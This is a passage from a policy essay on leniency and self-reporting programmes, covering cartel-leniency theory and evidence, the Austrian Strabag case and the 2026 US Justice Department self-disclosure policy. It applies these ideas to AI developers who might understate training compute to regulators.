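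Amnesty plus is for a firm that is too late to get immunity for one cartel but belongs to another that the authority doesn't know about. If the firm reports the second cartel, American prosecutors give it immunity for that cartel and also reduce its fine for the first. Suppose the second cartel has the same figures as the example, and the firm is sure that its partner won't talk. Silence costs 13 and reporting costs 30, so the firm would normally keep quiet, but a discount of more than 17 on the first fine makes reporting cheaper. Prosecutors can also seek a harsher sentence if the firm hides the second cartel and they find it later.

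The EU does not offer amnesty plus. One drawback of amnesty plus is that a firm expecting the discount can treat its second cartel as insurance against the discovery of its first, which slightly reduces the fines it can expect from joining both.

### What the models add

In the two-firm example, the cartel already exists and the only question is who will report it. Economists also ask whether leniency would stop firms from forming a cartel. Spagnolo (2004), in *Divide et Impera*, pointed out that a firm can secretly undercut the cartel's price and report the cartel at the same time, taking its partner's customers while leniency protects it from the fine. This makes cheating more attractive, so firms considering a cartel have less reason to trust each other.

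*The Effectiveness of Leniency Programs when Firms choose the Degree of Collusion* (Emons, 2020) gives conditions for calculating the size of this effect. Suppose a cartel earns each of two firms 20 a year, the fine is 100, the yearly chance of conviction is 10%, and there are no damages. After subtracting the expected fine of 10, a loyal firm keeps 10 a year. A firm that cheats takes both firms' profits, 40, for one year and then earns nothing because the cartel has collapsed. With leniency it keeps all 40, but without leniency it still risks that year's fine and keeps 30 on average.

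Let δ be the value today of one dollar of profit a year from now. Staying loyal to the cartel is worth 10/(1 − δ), while betraying it is worth 30 without leniency and 40 with it. The cartel is therefore stable without leniency if δ is at least 0.67, and with leniency only if δ is at least 0.75. Leniency breaks up cartels whose members are fairly impatient, with a δ between those two values. It makes no difference to firms with a δ of 0.9, for which loyalty is worth 100.

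Spagnolo also found that the best policy may be to pay the first reporter a reward equal to the other members' fines. In the two-firm example, the reporter would receive 100, pay 30 in damages and keep 70, so it would report even if it trusted its rival completely. A larger reward would be dangerous because the cartel as a group could make money by confessing.

*Optimal Corporate Leniency Programs* (Harrington, 2008) and *On the Design of Leniency Programs* (Chen and Rey, 2013) explain why only the first firm should get immunity. If both firms could get it, they could agree to confess together and pay only 30 each. If only one can, they would pay an average of 80 each when they confess together. In a cartel of ten, immunity for one firm would save the average member only a tenth of its fine. Harrington aims to make cheating on the cartel as tempting as possible, which requires full immunity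 for the first firm and no leniency for the rest.

By this reasoning, the European discounts for later applicants are a mistake, or at least have a drawback. A firm that can wait for its rival to report and still get half off its fine has less reason to hurry, and in the table its threshold rises from 15% to 25%. In return, the Commission gets a second witness, which may be worth having if the first firm's evidence is thin. Later applicants must provide evidence of significant added value, which limits how often the Commission rewards evidence it doesn't need.

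In *Leniency Programs and Cartel Prosecution*, Motta and Polo (2003) argued that firms should still be able to get leniency after an investigation has begun. A firm that thought its cartel was worth the risk last month will probably still think so this month unless something changes, such as an investigation opening. If the investigation raises the detection probability from 10% to 50%, the firm in the example will report whether or not it fears its rival will report first. The authority can then close the case sooner and use the time to investigate other industries. But firms know in advance that they can confess if an investigation opens, which lowers the expected penalty for forming a cartel. Leniency at this stage therefore makes most sense for an authority that lacks the resources to deter cartels without it.

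Emons shows how firms could exploit such a policy. They collude, both confess when an investigation opens, each with an even chance of immunity, and then go back to colluding. In his model, the chance of conviction rises with the number of markets firms rig, which gives them a reason to rig fewer if they intend to deny everything. Firms that intend to confess have no such reason, so they rig every market. They choose this plan when investigations are unlikely, so a moderate increase in investigations from a low level achieves nothing. Restricting leniency to the period before an investigation prevents this. But if firms are impatient enough, offering leniency both before and after an investigation opens still deters them better than offering it only before.

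The plan requires firms to trust each other again after both have confessed. That seems difficult when executives might go to prison, and less so when companies only pay fines.

### Cases nobody reports

All these results depend on the authority continuing to look for cartels itself. Harrington and Chang (2012), in *Endogenous Antitrust Enforcement in the Presence of a Corporate Leniency Program*, consider what happens if leniency cases take up its time. In their model, the detection probability is the chance that the authority hears about a cartel, multiplied by the share of such cases it investigates and the share of investigations it wins. If these are 25%, 80% and 50%, the detection probability is 10%. If leniency applications overload the staff and the authority wins only 25% of its non-leniency cases, the probability falls to 5%. In the two-firm example this raises the threshold for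 reporting to 19%, so the programme weakens firms' incentive to report.

Leniency can reduce or increase the number of cartels overall. A successful programme leaves fewer cartels to investigate, which frees up staff. Harrington and Chang find that leniency always reduces the number of cartels if leniency cases need few resources or if enforcement was very weak to begin with, but can increase it if leniency cases take as much work as others and penalties are low. They cite a 2007 account of about 60 people in the Commission's cartel directorate handling 50 cartels.

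When the authority is busy, leniency can shorten unstable cartels but prolong stable ones. Members of an unstable cartel mainly fear that a partner will report first, so leniency still threatens them. Members of a stable cartel trust each other and mainly fear the authority, so they gain when it is distracted. Authorities can't tell which effect is larger from the number of applications, because in the model leniency can reduce cartels without attracting any applications, or increase them while attracting many. Lapenta (2023) also warns, in *The future of leniency programmes*, a background note for the OECD, that authorities may shift resources to leniency cases and so reduce the threat that makes firms apply.

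### Someone else who can prove it

Firms race to report only when a second party could prove the offence. In cartel cases this has mostly been another company, but the US now also pays individuals to report. Under a programme announced in July 2025, a whistleblower can receive 15% to 30% of the money collected if a tip leads to criminal recoveries of at least $1 million. *Acting Deputy Assistant Attorney General Daniel Glad Delivers Keynote* describes this as a new race between insiders and their companies. To qualify, the crime must affect the postal service. The first award, of $1 million, went to a person who reported bid rigging in online used-car auctions, which qualified because car titles had been sent by post. Employees who took part in a cartel can also apply for leniency themselves.

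More people may be able to report an offence when it involves software. Glad noted in *Old Crime, New Code* that only a handful of executives might know about a traditional cartel. Price-fixing through an algorithm could be visible to the engineers who built it, the data scientists who chose its inputs and the account managers who sold it. If one of them reports first, the company may lose its chance of leniency while its lawyers are still discussing whether to apply.

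A developer that understates its own training compute has no partner in the offence. Other developers may suspect that the figure is false, but they don't have the developer's logs, and they have no violation of their own that requires immunity. The engineers who ran the training could prove the figure is false, and the cloud company that rented out the chips might be able to as well. For this developer, q is the chance that one of the engineers or the cloud company reports.

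## What the evidence shows about cartel leniency

Cartel leniency has existed long enough for economists to test these models on real cases, but they don't know how many cartels exist, because undetected ones appear in no dataset. If an authority uncovers ten cartels one year and five the next, firms may be forming fewer cartels, or the authority may have got worse at finding them. Leniency applications are also few. The US Justice Department received between 3 and 25 a year from 1994 to 2010, according to *Criminal Cartel Enforcement* (2011), a report by GAO, the audit office of Congress.

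### Inferring hidden cartels from discovered ones

Miller (2009), in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, used the timing of cartel discoveries to test whether leniency improves detection and deters new cartels. He examined every criminal charge in US cartel cases over 20 years, a period that includes the 1993 leniency reform. If leniency makes existing cartels easier to detect, discoveries should jump immediately after the reform. If it also deters firms from forming new cartels, discoveries should then fall as fewer cartels remain to be found.

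Discoveries followed this pattern, rising immediately after the reform and then quickly falling back to their earlier level, according to Lapenta's summary of the results. The rise remained after Miller controlled for the business cycle, the Antitrust Division's budget and the size of fines.

It may seem odd to treat a return to the old level as a sign of deterrence. An invented example shows why it could be one, and also why it might not be:

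| | Before leniency | Just after | Later, if leniency deters | Later, if detection weakens again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active cartels | 100 | 100 | 50 | 100 |
| Yearly chance of discovery | 10% | 20% | 20% | 10% |
| Discovered each year | 10 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Collapse by themselves each year | 10 | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| Formed each year | 20 | 20 | 15 | 20 |

In this example, leniency doubles the chance of discovery, so discoveries jump from 10 to 20. If firms kept forming 20 cartels a year, the number of active cartels would drop to about 67 and discoveries would settle at about 13. Discoveries can return to 10 only if firms form fewer cartels, as in the fourth column, or if the authority goes back to finding only 10% of active cartels, as in the last column. Discoveries go from 10 to 20 and back to 10 in both cases, so an outsider who sees only those counts can't tell which happened.

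In Harrington and Chang's model, the result in the last column could come about because leniency cases take up time that officials used to spend looking for other cartels. Lapenta adds that Miller had to assume discovered cartels are representative of hidden ones. Miller's evidence that leniency helped the Justice Department find cartels is therefore stronger than his evidence that it deterred them.

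The early European results were less encouraging. Brenner (2009) studied 61 cartels that the European Commission fined between 1990 and 2003. After the EU introduced leniency in 1996, investigations became about a year and a half shorter, which suggests that confessions gave officials better evidence. But Brenner found no increase in the number of cartels detected. In theory, detected cartels should also have lasted longer than before at first, because leniency breaks up the least stable cartels and leaves the durable ones to be discovered. Brenner didn't find this either.

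The EU's original offer may have been too weak, since it didn't guarantee anyone full immunity. Zhou (2016), in *The Dynamics of Leniency Application and the Knock-on Effect of Cartel Enforcement*, examined 127 cartels that the Commission decided on between 1996 and 2014. Under the 1996 rules, a firm applied before the investigation began in 24% of detected cartels. After the 2002 reform promised full immunity to the first firm to report, that share nearly tripled. Zhou also attributes an increase in early applications to the reform after using a statistical model to control for economic conditions and firms' past records. Of two earlier studies of the reform, De (2010) found no significant effect, while Zhou (2012) found that it worked as intended.

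Other researchers study firms in general instead of cartel cases. *The effects of global leniency programs on margins and mergers* compares firms in countries that passed leniency laws with similar firms in countries that hadn't. It estimates that a leniency law raises the yearly value of mergers from 0.6% to 1.3% of the previous year's total assets, and concludes that firms merge to replace the market power they had from a cartel. Heim and colleagues (2022) found that firms also bought more minority stakes in domestic companies after their country adopted an effective leniency programme, perhaps to keep collusion stable. Both findings suggest that leniency makes collusion harder, but that customers gain less if firms find another way to keep prices high.

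### Laboratory experiments

In laboratory experiments, researchers can see every cartel, including those that nobody reports. Students usually play the firms, compete on price and are paid according to their firm's profits. The researchers randomly choose which groups can confess in return for leniency. In most of these experiments, leniency leads to fewer cartels, more discoveries and lower prices.

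Bigoni and colleagues (2015) varied the fine and the chance of detection separately. With leniency available, a high fine deterred cartels strongly even when the authority had no chance of finding them itself. They attribute this to distrust among players, who feared that a partner would report. Without leniency, the chance of detection mattered more, and players used low fines to punish partners who had cheated.

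This fits the two-firm example above. If the detection probability falls to zero, silence costs 130q on average, where q is the chance that the rival reports. Reporting first still costs 30, so a firm reports once it thinks q exceeds 23%. Chowdhury and Wandschneider (2018) likewise found that leniency works better with a low chance of detection and a high fine than with a high chance and a low fine. Bigoni and colleagues (2012) tested Spagnolo's idea of using the partners' fines to pay the firm that reports, and found it effective.

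In most early experiments, players could exchange only structured messages about prices. Dijkstra and colleagues (2021) and Andres and colleagues (2021) found that leniency is less effective when players can write whatever they like, presumably because conversation builds trust. Real executives can talk freely, so these results are probably more realistic.

In an experiment, Kim and Noussair varied the size of the fine and the number of firms that could get leniency. Unlike most researchers, they found that leniency exposed more cartels without reducing the number that players formed. Higher fines led to more confessions, but offering immunity to more than one firm didn't reduce cartel formation. This is some evidence against the European practice of rewarding later applicants, although their players didn't have to prove anything in court.

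Several experiments also suggest that cartels that survive under leniency are more stable, and in some experiments they charge higher prices. Selection could partly explain this, since leniency weeds out groups whose members distrust each other. A programme can therefore reduce the number of cartels while leaving the most harmful ones in place.

Some leniency rules had effects that their designers wouldn't want. Clemens and Rau (2019) found that more firms became ringleaders when ringleaders couldn't get leniency. This is probably because partners can more easily trust a firm that can't profit from confessing. Brisset, Cochard and Lambert tested amnesty plus, the discount for reporting a second cartel, by having pairs of players interact in two markets. The discount led to more reports when fines were high, but more cartels when fines were low.

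Students with a small sum at stake may not behave like a board facing a $100 million fine or an executive facing prison. Experiments with professionals often, but not always, give the same results as those with students.

### Who confesses, and when

A leniency programme is most useful when it tells the authority about a violation it didn't know about. Marshall, Marx and Mezzetti (2013), in *Antitrust Leniency with Multi-Product Colluders*, estimated that this is rare in the United States. They put 80% to 90% of applications in the Justice Department's Type B category, for late reports. Critics of leniency have made much of this estimate, but it comes from interviews with defence lawyers. The Department's own figures, which GAO analysed, are quite different:

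| Successful US applications | Fiscal years 1998–2003 | Fiscal years 2005–2010 |
|---|---|---|
| The Department knew nothing about the cartel (Type A) | 17 (31%) | 33 (59%) |
| The Department already had information (Type B) | 23 (43%) | 13 (23%) |
| The firm was under investigation for another cartel (amnesty plus) | 14 (26%) | 10 (18%) |

Even if every amnesty plus case counts as late, late applications make up 69% of the total in the earlier period and 41% in the later one. The lawyers' estimate therefore looks too high, at least for successful applications.

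The 2004 law on applicants' damages came between the two periods, but GAO couldn't attribute the shift to it. Total applications barely changed, from 78 to 81, and more countries were introducing their own leniency programmes, which gave firms another reason to report early. The law did clearly prompt some unfounded applications. In fiscal year 2005, firms withdrew or the Department rejected 19 of 25 applications, 17 of them because there was no criminal violation. Officials said companies had rushed to report borderline conduct in case it qualified them for the new protection.

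In the EU, Zhou counted 338 applications, of which 184 (54%) came after an investigation had opened. This share can be high even when leniency exposes the cartels, because the EU also gives discounts to later applicants. If one firm's confession starts an investigation and three partners then follow, 75% of the applications in that case are late. Ysewyn and Kahmann (2018), whose review Lapenta cites, found that all but two of the Commission's cartel investigations that led to decisions between 2006 and 2017 began with an immunity applicant.

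There is less evidence that firms race to confess. Zhou found that successive applications in the same cartel came about 32 weeks apart on average, with a median of 16. Zhou and Gartner's *Delays in Leniency Application*, which covers 16 years of EU decisions, found that firms often confessed long after their cartel had collapsed. Those confessions help the authority punish the cartel and help victims claim damages, but they come too late to stop the harm.

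Marshall and colleagues give a plausible reason for the delays. The managers who run a cartel could lose their jobs if it is discovered, whether or not the firm gets immunity. The board decides whether to apply for leniency, but it may not know the cartel exists. It rarely pays for an internal investigation unless an employee raises concerns, officials open an investigation, or prosecutors pursue the firm over another product. If an employee has raised concerns inside one firm, its rivals probably don't know, so the board has time to decide. It may consider whether the cartel could stay hidden for another five years, after which the limitation period would protect the firm.

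Investigations in one market seem to prompt confessions in others. Zhou looked at 176 leniency applications from cartels that shared members with other cartels. Of these, 78 (44%) came within six months of a surprise inspection in another market where at least one member of the applicant's cartel had also colluded. Oddly, opening an investigation didn't raise the rate of applications in the investigated market.

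### Repeat offenders and generous discounts

Some firms have confessed many times. Akzo Nobel, a Dutch chemicals company, took part in nine EU cartels that ran between 1987 and 2007, according to FREE Policy Briefs (2016). It received seven leniency reductions, including full immunity three times, and its fines were raised only once for repeat offending. It colluded with largely the same partners from cartel to cartel, including Arkema in six of them.

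*The EU Leniency Programme and Recidivism* (2014), a working paper, estimates the fine reductions of 67 firms with several offences and finds that their predicted reductions were about 20 percentage points larger than those of single offenders. On a €100 million fine, another 20 points would save a firm €20 million. In the published version, Marvão (2016) concludes that firms can "learn how to play the leniency game", either by learning how to cheat or how to report.

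Under the first explanation, a firm exploits the programme by planning to collude, confess and collude again. Under the second, a firm that gets caught once searches its other divisions and reports what it finds, as the authority wants, and its applications improve with experience. Zhou's evidence on confessions after inspections in other markets fits the second explanation. Many multiple offenders also ran several cartels at once, some of them dating from before the EU had a leniency programme. A long record doesn't guarantee lenient treatment either. In the EU cases of 2001 to 2012 that Marshall and colleagues reviewed, Roche colluded in 13 products and BASF in 11, and neither got full immunity for any of them.

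Marshall and colleagues nevertheless show in a model that firms might exploit policies that link leniency across products, such as amnesty plus. A firm could form a "sacrificial" cartel in a minor product to protect a more valuable one. They don't document a firm doing this, but they describe one that hid its larger violation. Prosecutors pursuing the citric acid cartel asked Kuno Sommer, a Roche employee, whether he was also involved in a vitamins cartel. He denied it. Roche later paid a $500 million US fine over the vitamins cartel, and Sommer served four months in prison for price-fixing and perjury.

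Marvão and Spagnolo instead criticise what they call leniency inflation, the growth over time in both the share of convicted firms that get reduced fines and the average discount. A note published by the OECD reports their finding that 52% of all firms convicted in EU cartel cases between 1998 and October 2014 received some reduction. Discounts for firms that report later weaken the incentive to report first, as in the earlier example where the second firm gets half off its fine. Marvão and Spagnolo suspect that leniency inflation, together with applicants' exposure to damages claims, may have contributed to a fall in applications and convictions in the EU.

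Brenner's finding that investigations became shorter gives some support to the Commission's defence that later applicants supply evidence it needs. A case in Austria showed how useful a late confession can be and how much it can leave out.

### Strabag's three missing projects

In spring 2017 Austrian officials searched construction companies that they suspected of rigging bids. They seized more than 70,000 paper documents and 57 terabytes of data, according to the Austrian Federal Competition Authority's *FAQs on the AFCA's Construction Cartel Investigation* (2026). The cartel had divided up thousands of projects. Kostmann, the first firm to apply for leniency, got full immunity. Strabag, one of the largest members, applied after the investigation had begun and still earned a large discount. In October 2021 the Cartel Court fined Strabag €45.37 million.

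In a separate criminal investigation, public prosecutors found three further projects that Strabag hadn't disclosed. In 2022 the competition authority asked the Cartel Court to reopen the fine. The court refused, but the Supreme Court overruled it in May 2023. On 11 March 2026 the Cartel Court withdrew Strabag's leniency and raised the fine to €146 million, the largest in Austrian antitrust history, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Austrian Construction Cartel*. Nobody disputed that Strabag had known about the projects and failed to report them, so the court had to decide whether it was to blame. It found that Strabag was, because the information was available to the same group of officials who had handled its cooperation.

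STRABAG (2026) accepted the increase of €100.63 million in a settlement, but maintained that it had cooperated extensively and contributed significantly to clarifying the facts. That is probably true. Wolters Kluwer explains that the authority already had most of the raw material, and that Strabag helped by making sense of it. A late applicant can be useful in this way even if it reveals no new cartel, but this help justifies a discount only if the resulting account is complete.

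It is hard to say why Strabag left out three projects out of thousands. They can't have made much difference to the fine. Bid-rigging is a crime in Austria, so Strabag may have worried that naming a project could expose the people who had worked on it to prosecution.

The threat of losing leniency worked in the end, but only because prosecutors happened to be examining the same industry. The Austrian court calculated the new fine as if Strabag had never had leniency, using more recent and higher turnover figures. Strabag lost its discount but paid no separate penalty for the omission. On those terms, a firm that leaves something out of its confession risks little more than the fine it would have faced without confessing. In Kaplow and Shavell's model, by contrast, the authority keeps checking firms that confess and imposes the maximum penalty on those that lie.

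The Bundeskartellanwalt, Austria's federal cartel prosecutor, assumes that firms do not disclose everything. His office's activity report, the *Tätigkeitsbericht 2025*, says of settlements in the construction cases that companies naturally admit only to agreements for which they or the authorities have sufficient evidence.

### Why firms stopped applying

Between 2015 and 2021, leniency applications fell by 65% across the 51 jurisdictions for which Lapenta had complete figures, and by 58% in OECD countries. The fall was 60% in Europe and about as steep in Asia-Pacific and Latin America. The pandemic can't explain most of the decline, because by 2019 the average number of applications was already 42% lower than in 2015.

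Competition authorities had come to depend on confessions to detect cartels. In a 2017 survey, they said that leniency accounted for about half of the cartels detected in countries such as Canada and Germany, and for 80% in the EU.

Lapenta doubts the optimistic explanation that leniency worked so well that few cartels remain. Some studies of the EU and the United States suggest that a large and fairly stable share of cartels goes undetected, though these studies rely on strong assumptions.

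Many people, especially lawyers, attribute the fall in leniency applications to damages suits. Confessing became riskier in Europe as countries made it easier for victims to sue. Lapenta looked at nine EU countries that had recently made this change, and applications declined in most of them afterwards. But in some the decline had started before the change, and the United States saw a similar fall without any recent change in its rules on damages. In an experiment by Bodnar and colleagues (2021), players in a three-firm market reported less often when victims could sue, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The later version of the study (2023) found that damages claims prevented some cartels but made the others more stable, and that protecting the firm that reports removed the added stability.

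GAO asked 15 American defence lawyers about 18 successful leniency applications. They said avoiding prison and fines was the strongest motive both before and after the 2004 law, and relief from damages had only a slight effect. So damages have probably deterred some applicants, but they can't account for a fall of this size.

 

Weak independent detection is probably a more serious problem, because a firm has little reason to seek immunity if it doesn't expect anyone to find its cartel. *Corporate criminals in a market context* (Auriol, Hjelmeng and Søreide, 2023) predicts that leniency applications will decline as authorities rely more on self-reporting, and finds that the data support this.

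Officials described the same process at a 2023 meeting, recorded in the OECD's *Summary of Discussion of the Roundtable on The Future of Effective Leniency* (2024). Bill Baer, a former head of the US Antitrust Division, said that most American cartel investigations had come from leniency applications while other ways of detecting cartels declined. He also blamed the cost of applying in many countries, each with its own procedure. Jonathan Kanter, who chaired the meeting, said that firms were using applications as insurance and often cooperated poorly afterwards.

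Some countries escaped the decline in applications. New Zealand reported a significant increase after it made cartels a crime in 2021, which fits the experiments in which heavier penalties produced more confessions. Lithuania also saw an increase, and its delegate thought this might be because damages suits have been slower to arrive there. Türkiye saw no significant fall and had no firm explanation.

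More recent figures are patchy. In 2023 Lapenta noted that applications had picked up in Brazil, the EU and Italy, but thought it too early to call this a reversal. That same year, Italy's delegate described the country's experience with leniency as poor. In its account of the Strabag ruling in 2026, Wolters Kluwer still described a downward trend across the EU and the OECD, citing the OECD's 2023 report.

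## Self-reporting foreign bribery to the US Justice Department

Bribery cases usually involve no rival company that might report first. The official who took the money and the agent who delivered it would incriminate themselves by talking. A company that discovers it has paid bribes is therefore in much the same position as a developer that discovers it understated a training run. The US Justice Department has spent ten years refining the leniency it offers such companies.

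The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act (FCPA) of 1977 makes it a crime to bribe foreign officials in order to win or keep business. The Justice Department prosecutes crimes under the Act, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, brings civil cases against listed companies.

The Act also requires listed companies to keep accurate books and records, and knowingly falsifying them is a crime. Bribes are usually recorded as something else, such as a "consulting fee", and prosecutors can charge the false record even if they can't prove who ended up with the money. They have six years to charge criminal violations of the record-keeping rules, compared with five for bribery, according to Baker Botts' *Takeaways from the Pause on Foreign Corrupt Practices Act Enforcement*. A false ledger entry can also make the accounts that the company files with the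 SEC false, although the entry itself isn't a false statement to a regulator because the company hasn't filed it with anyone.

### From discretion to a promise

Prosecutors rewarded self-reporting before they had a written policy for it. In 2010 the Justice Department agreed not to prosecute the oil-services company Noble for bribery, citing its early disclosure, cooperation and remedial measures (White & Case, 2026). But Noble couldn't have counted on leniency when it came forward, and neither could companies that reported under the antitrust programme between 1978 and 1993.

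The Department's FCPA unit piloted a self-reporting policy in 2016, and the whole Criminal Division adopted it in 2018, according to the Department of Justice's *Corporate Enforcement*. By January 2023, a company that disclosed, cooperated and repaired its controls could presume that it would get a declination, a decision not to charge it, but it still had to give up its profits from the violation (disgorgement). Covington's *DOJ's Criminal Division Sweetens the Pot for Companies* (2023) lists what could defeat the presumption, including executives' involvement, a large profit, pervasive misconduct and repeat offending.

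In May 2025 the Criminal Division turned the presumption into a commitment. Under the Department of Justice's *Criminal Division Corporate Enforcement and Voluntary Self-Disclosure Policy*, prosecutors "will decline" to charge a company that meets the conditions. On 10 March 2026 the Department extended this approach to all corporate crime except antitrust. The new policy replaced several other policies, including one that federal prosecutors in Manhattan had issued two weeks earlier.

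### The 2026 policy, step by step

Prosecutors decline to charge a company (a "declination") if it disclosed the misconduct voluntarily, cooperated fully and put things right promptly, and if there were no aggravating circumstances. The company must still hand over all its profits from the violation and compensate any victims, but it pays no fine.

To cooperate fully under the 2025 text, a company must disclose every relevant fact that isn't legally privileged, including facts that prosecutors haven't asked about. It must identify everyone involved, regardless of rank, and attribute each fact to a specific source instead of offering a general narrative. It must also find documents held abroad and make employees available for interviews. The new policy is just as demanding, according to the National Law Review's *Department of Justice Issues First Department-Wide Corporate Criminal Enforcement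 and Voluntary Self-Disclosure* (2026). These rules are the Department's main protection against partial disclosure, because a bribery case has no cartel partners who could expose what the company left out.

To put things right, the company must analyse what caused the misconduct, run an effective compliance programme, and discipline the people responsible and the supervisors who failed to stop them. It must also keep its business records, including messages on apps that delete them automatically.

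The aggravating circumstances are the seriousness of the offence, how egregious or widespread it was inside the company, the harm it caused, and repeat offending. An earlier criminal conviction or settlement counts as repeat offending if it came in the last five years, or if it involved similar misconduct, however old it is. Prosecutors may decline to charge a company despite these circumstances.

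Senior executives' involvement is no longer on the list. Davis Polk's *DOJ announces self-disclosure policy for all criminal cases* (2026) welcomes this, because a company won't lose its declination if investigators find that the misconduct went higher up than the company first thought. But the change also means that a company whose chief executive ordered the bribes can be treated as leniently as one whose regional salesman paid them in secret.

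A company that reports in good faith, cooperates and puts things right may still fail to qualify, either because its report didn't count as voluntary under the policy (a "near miss") or because of aggravating circumstances. Unless those circumstances are particularly egregious or there are several of them, the Department will offer a non-prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors don't charge the company if it pays and meets set conditions. The agreement lasts less than three years and doesn't require a monitor, an outside expert paid by the company to check its conduct. Prosecutors also set the fine 50% to 75% below the low end of the range in the federal sentencing guidelines.

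In all other cases, the prosecutor decides the form of the settlement, and the fine reduction can't exceed 50%. This applies to a company that keeps quiet, gets caught and then cooperates.

Suppose a company made $10 million from a bribe and the low end of its fine range is $40 million (the numbers are invented):

| What the company does | Profit handed over | Fine | Total, in $ million |
|---|---|---|---|
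| Reports and meets every condition | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Reports, but has a near miss | 10 | 10 to 20 | 20 to 30 |
| Says nothing, is caught and cooperates fully | 10 | at least 20 | at least 30 |
| Says nothing, is caught and doesn't cooperate | 10 | 40 or more | 50 or more |

The 2025 policy gave every near miss a fixed 75% off. Paul, Weiss' *DOJ Releases First-Ever Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* says the new range lets prosecutors reward better cooperation. But a near miss can now cost $30 million, as much as the best outcome for a company that waited to be caught. The company that reported would then gain only the non-prosecution agreement and the absence of a monitor. Even the non-prosecution agreement isn't exclusive to companies that report. Debevoise & Plimpton's *DOJ Announces Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026) cites a footnote suggesting that a company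 that never reported could still get a declination under other Department policies.

### Who should accept the offer

Disgorgement makes this policy hard to exploit. Admati and colleagues worry that generous discounts encourage misconduct, but a company that plans to bribe and then confess would lose everything it gained. Disgorgement works well for bribery because a bribe typically wins a particular contract, and accountants can estimate the profit from it.

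The same rule makes confession unattractive to a company that bribed deliberately. If it has a 20% chance of being caught and would then cooperate fully, staying silent costs it an average of $6 million, compared with $10 million for a declination. Reporting looks cheaper only if the company thinks the chance of detection is above a third, so, like a cartel member, it has no reason to confess until detection becomes more likely.

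The offer should therefore appeal mainly to boards that have just learned of bribery or of a higher risk of being caught. A board might discover that a subsidiary was paying bribes, or an employee's complaint might raise the chance of detection from 20% to 50%. Silence would then cost an average of $15 million, more than reporting would. So the policy may be good at exposing bribery that a company's leaders didn't know about, but much worse at exposing bribery they approved.

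The policy also offers nothing to the people who paid the bribes. It covers only companies, as A&O Shearman's *U.S. DOJ releases new uniform corporate enforcement policy* explains, and a company earns its declination (a decision not to prosecute) partly by identifying the individuals involved. The antitrust programme's Type A leniency, by contrast, protects cooperating employees along with the firm. Angelucci and Han's model supports denying leniency to employees when the employer finds the evidence itself. In practice, though, this gives the managers who know most about a bribe the strongest reason to hide it from the board.

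### What counts as voluntary

The company must report in good faith to the appropriate part of the Justice Department, which must not already know about the misconduct. The company often can't tell whether the department knows, because prosecutors don't announce their investigations and may have heard from a foreign authority, a bank or a former employee. An applicant for antitrust leniency can ask whether a marker is available before it confesses, but under the bribery policy a company learns whether it qualifies only after it discloses. The 2026 text directs prosecutors to inform the company as soon as practicable. Davis Polk say that companies used to wait until the end of the investigation to find out, often for years. The company in the example would not have known during that time whether its report would cost $10 million or up to three times as much.

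A company must also report before there is an imminent threat of exposure or government investigation. In October 2026 the network-equipment maker Extreme Networks got the first near-miss non-prosecution agreement under the new policy, in an export-control case, because it had disclosed when it already expected press coverage, according to Morrison Foerster's *DOJ National Security Division Issues First “Near-Miss” Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2026). The National Security Division had declined to prosecute Bosch in June.

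This test follows Kaplow and Shavell's advice to give smaller discounts as the evidence against a suspect builds up, but the drop is abrupt. In the example, reporting costs the company $10 million the day before a reporter calls and at least $20 million the day after. At $20 million, silence is cheaper unless the company thinks its chance of being caught is above two thirds, and with only the minimum discount, reporting never saves it money. A company that thinks it has missed its chance of a declination may therefore wait to see whether the article leads to anything.

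The company must report reasonably promptly after becoming aware of the misconduct, and under the 2025 text it must prove that it did. There is no general deadline. The Department encourages companies to report even before they finish investigating. Early reporting lets prosecutors act before the evidence disappears, but it is uncomfortable for a board that has only one employee's suspicion and doesn't yet know whether anyone committed a crime.

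### The 120-day rule

If an employee who reports misconduct internally also tells the Justice Department, which pays awards for some tips, the Department could easily find out before the company has had time to investigate. The company's own report would then not normally count as voluntary. Under an exception in the policy, the company can still get a declination if it reports as soon as reasonably practicable, and no later than 120 days, after receiving the employee's internal report.

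For example, an accountant tells her employer on 1 March that a sales agent is passing money to officials, then tells prosecutors on 10 March. The company has until 29 June at the latest to report itself. If it investigates quickly and reports in May, it can still get a declination, although prosecutors have known about the bribes for two months. If it reports in July, it qualifies as a near miss at best. The 2025 version simply allowed 120 days, but under the 2026 wording, a company that has the facts after three weeks and then waits three months could lose its declination.

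The rule gives a company a reason to act on every serious complaint, since it can't know whether the employee has also gone to the government. It also gives companies a reason to make internal reporting safe and easy. The extra time is counted from the internal report, so a company gets none if its employee goes straight to prosecutors. The employee plays the same role as the rival in the two-firm example, except that the company usually gets a warning and a head start.

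### When the company already had to report

A report doesn't count as voluntary if the company was already obliged to make it. The 2025 text requires that the company had "no preexisting obligation to disclose the misconduct to the Department of ...", and Debevoise & Plimpton describe the 2026 test in nearly the same words. For example, a company that had settled an earlier case and promised to report any further violations would fail this test. The Department has already given something in return for that promise, so it has no reason to give more when the company keeps it.

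Read literally, the test would not disqualify an AI developer that had to correct a statement in a licence application, because the developer would owe the correction to the licensing authority, not the Justice Department. But reports made only to regulators generally don't qualify, although the 2026 policy lets prosecutors accept one made in good faith if the circumstances justify it. The National Law Review article calls this exception potentially valuable for companies that go to a regulator without realising that their conduct may be criminal. A developer that wrote only to the licensing authority would be relying on prosecutors' discretion. If the authority then passed the letter on, prosecutors would know about the misconduct before the developer told them. The safe course would be to write to the authority and the Justice Department on the same day, which is a lot to ask of a company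 that thinks it is correcting an arithmetic mistake.

The existing-duty test would do more damage if the licensing authority copied it into its own leniency policy. A licence would almost certainly require the holder to keep its statements accurate. New York already makes large developers renew their disclosure statements when the information materially changes. Every correction would then fulfil an existing obligation, so none would count as voluntary, and the policy would cover hardly any of the false statements it was written for.

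Suppose the fine for a false compute figure is 100, a developer that fails to correct it pays another 20 if the authority finds out, and the chance of detection is 20%. Staying silent then costs 24 on average. If correcting the figure earns no discount, it costs 100, and the developer will keep quiet unless it thinks its chance of being caught is above 83%. If the penalty after a correction is below 24, the developer will correct the figure. A duty to correct raises the average cost of silence a little, but it can't replace a discount when detection is unlikely.

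A good argument against leniency is that if companies get a reduced penalty for doing what the law already requires, they may take the requirement less seriously and treat the original filing as a draft they can correct later for a small penalty. The authority can limit this by reducing penalties only for corrections that arrive before it has asked any questions, and by keeping the reduced penalty well above zero.

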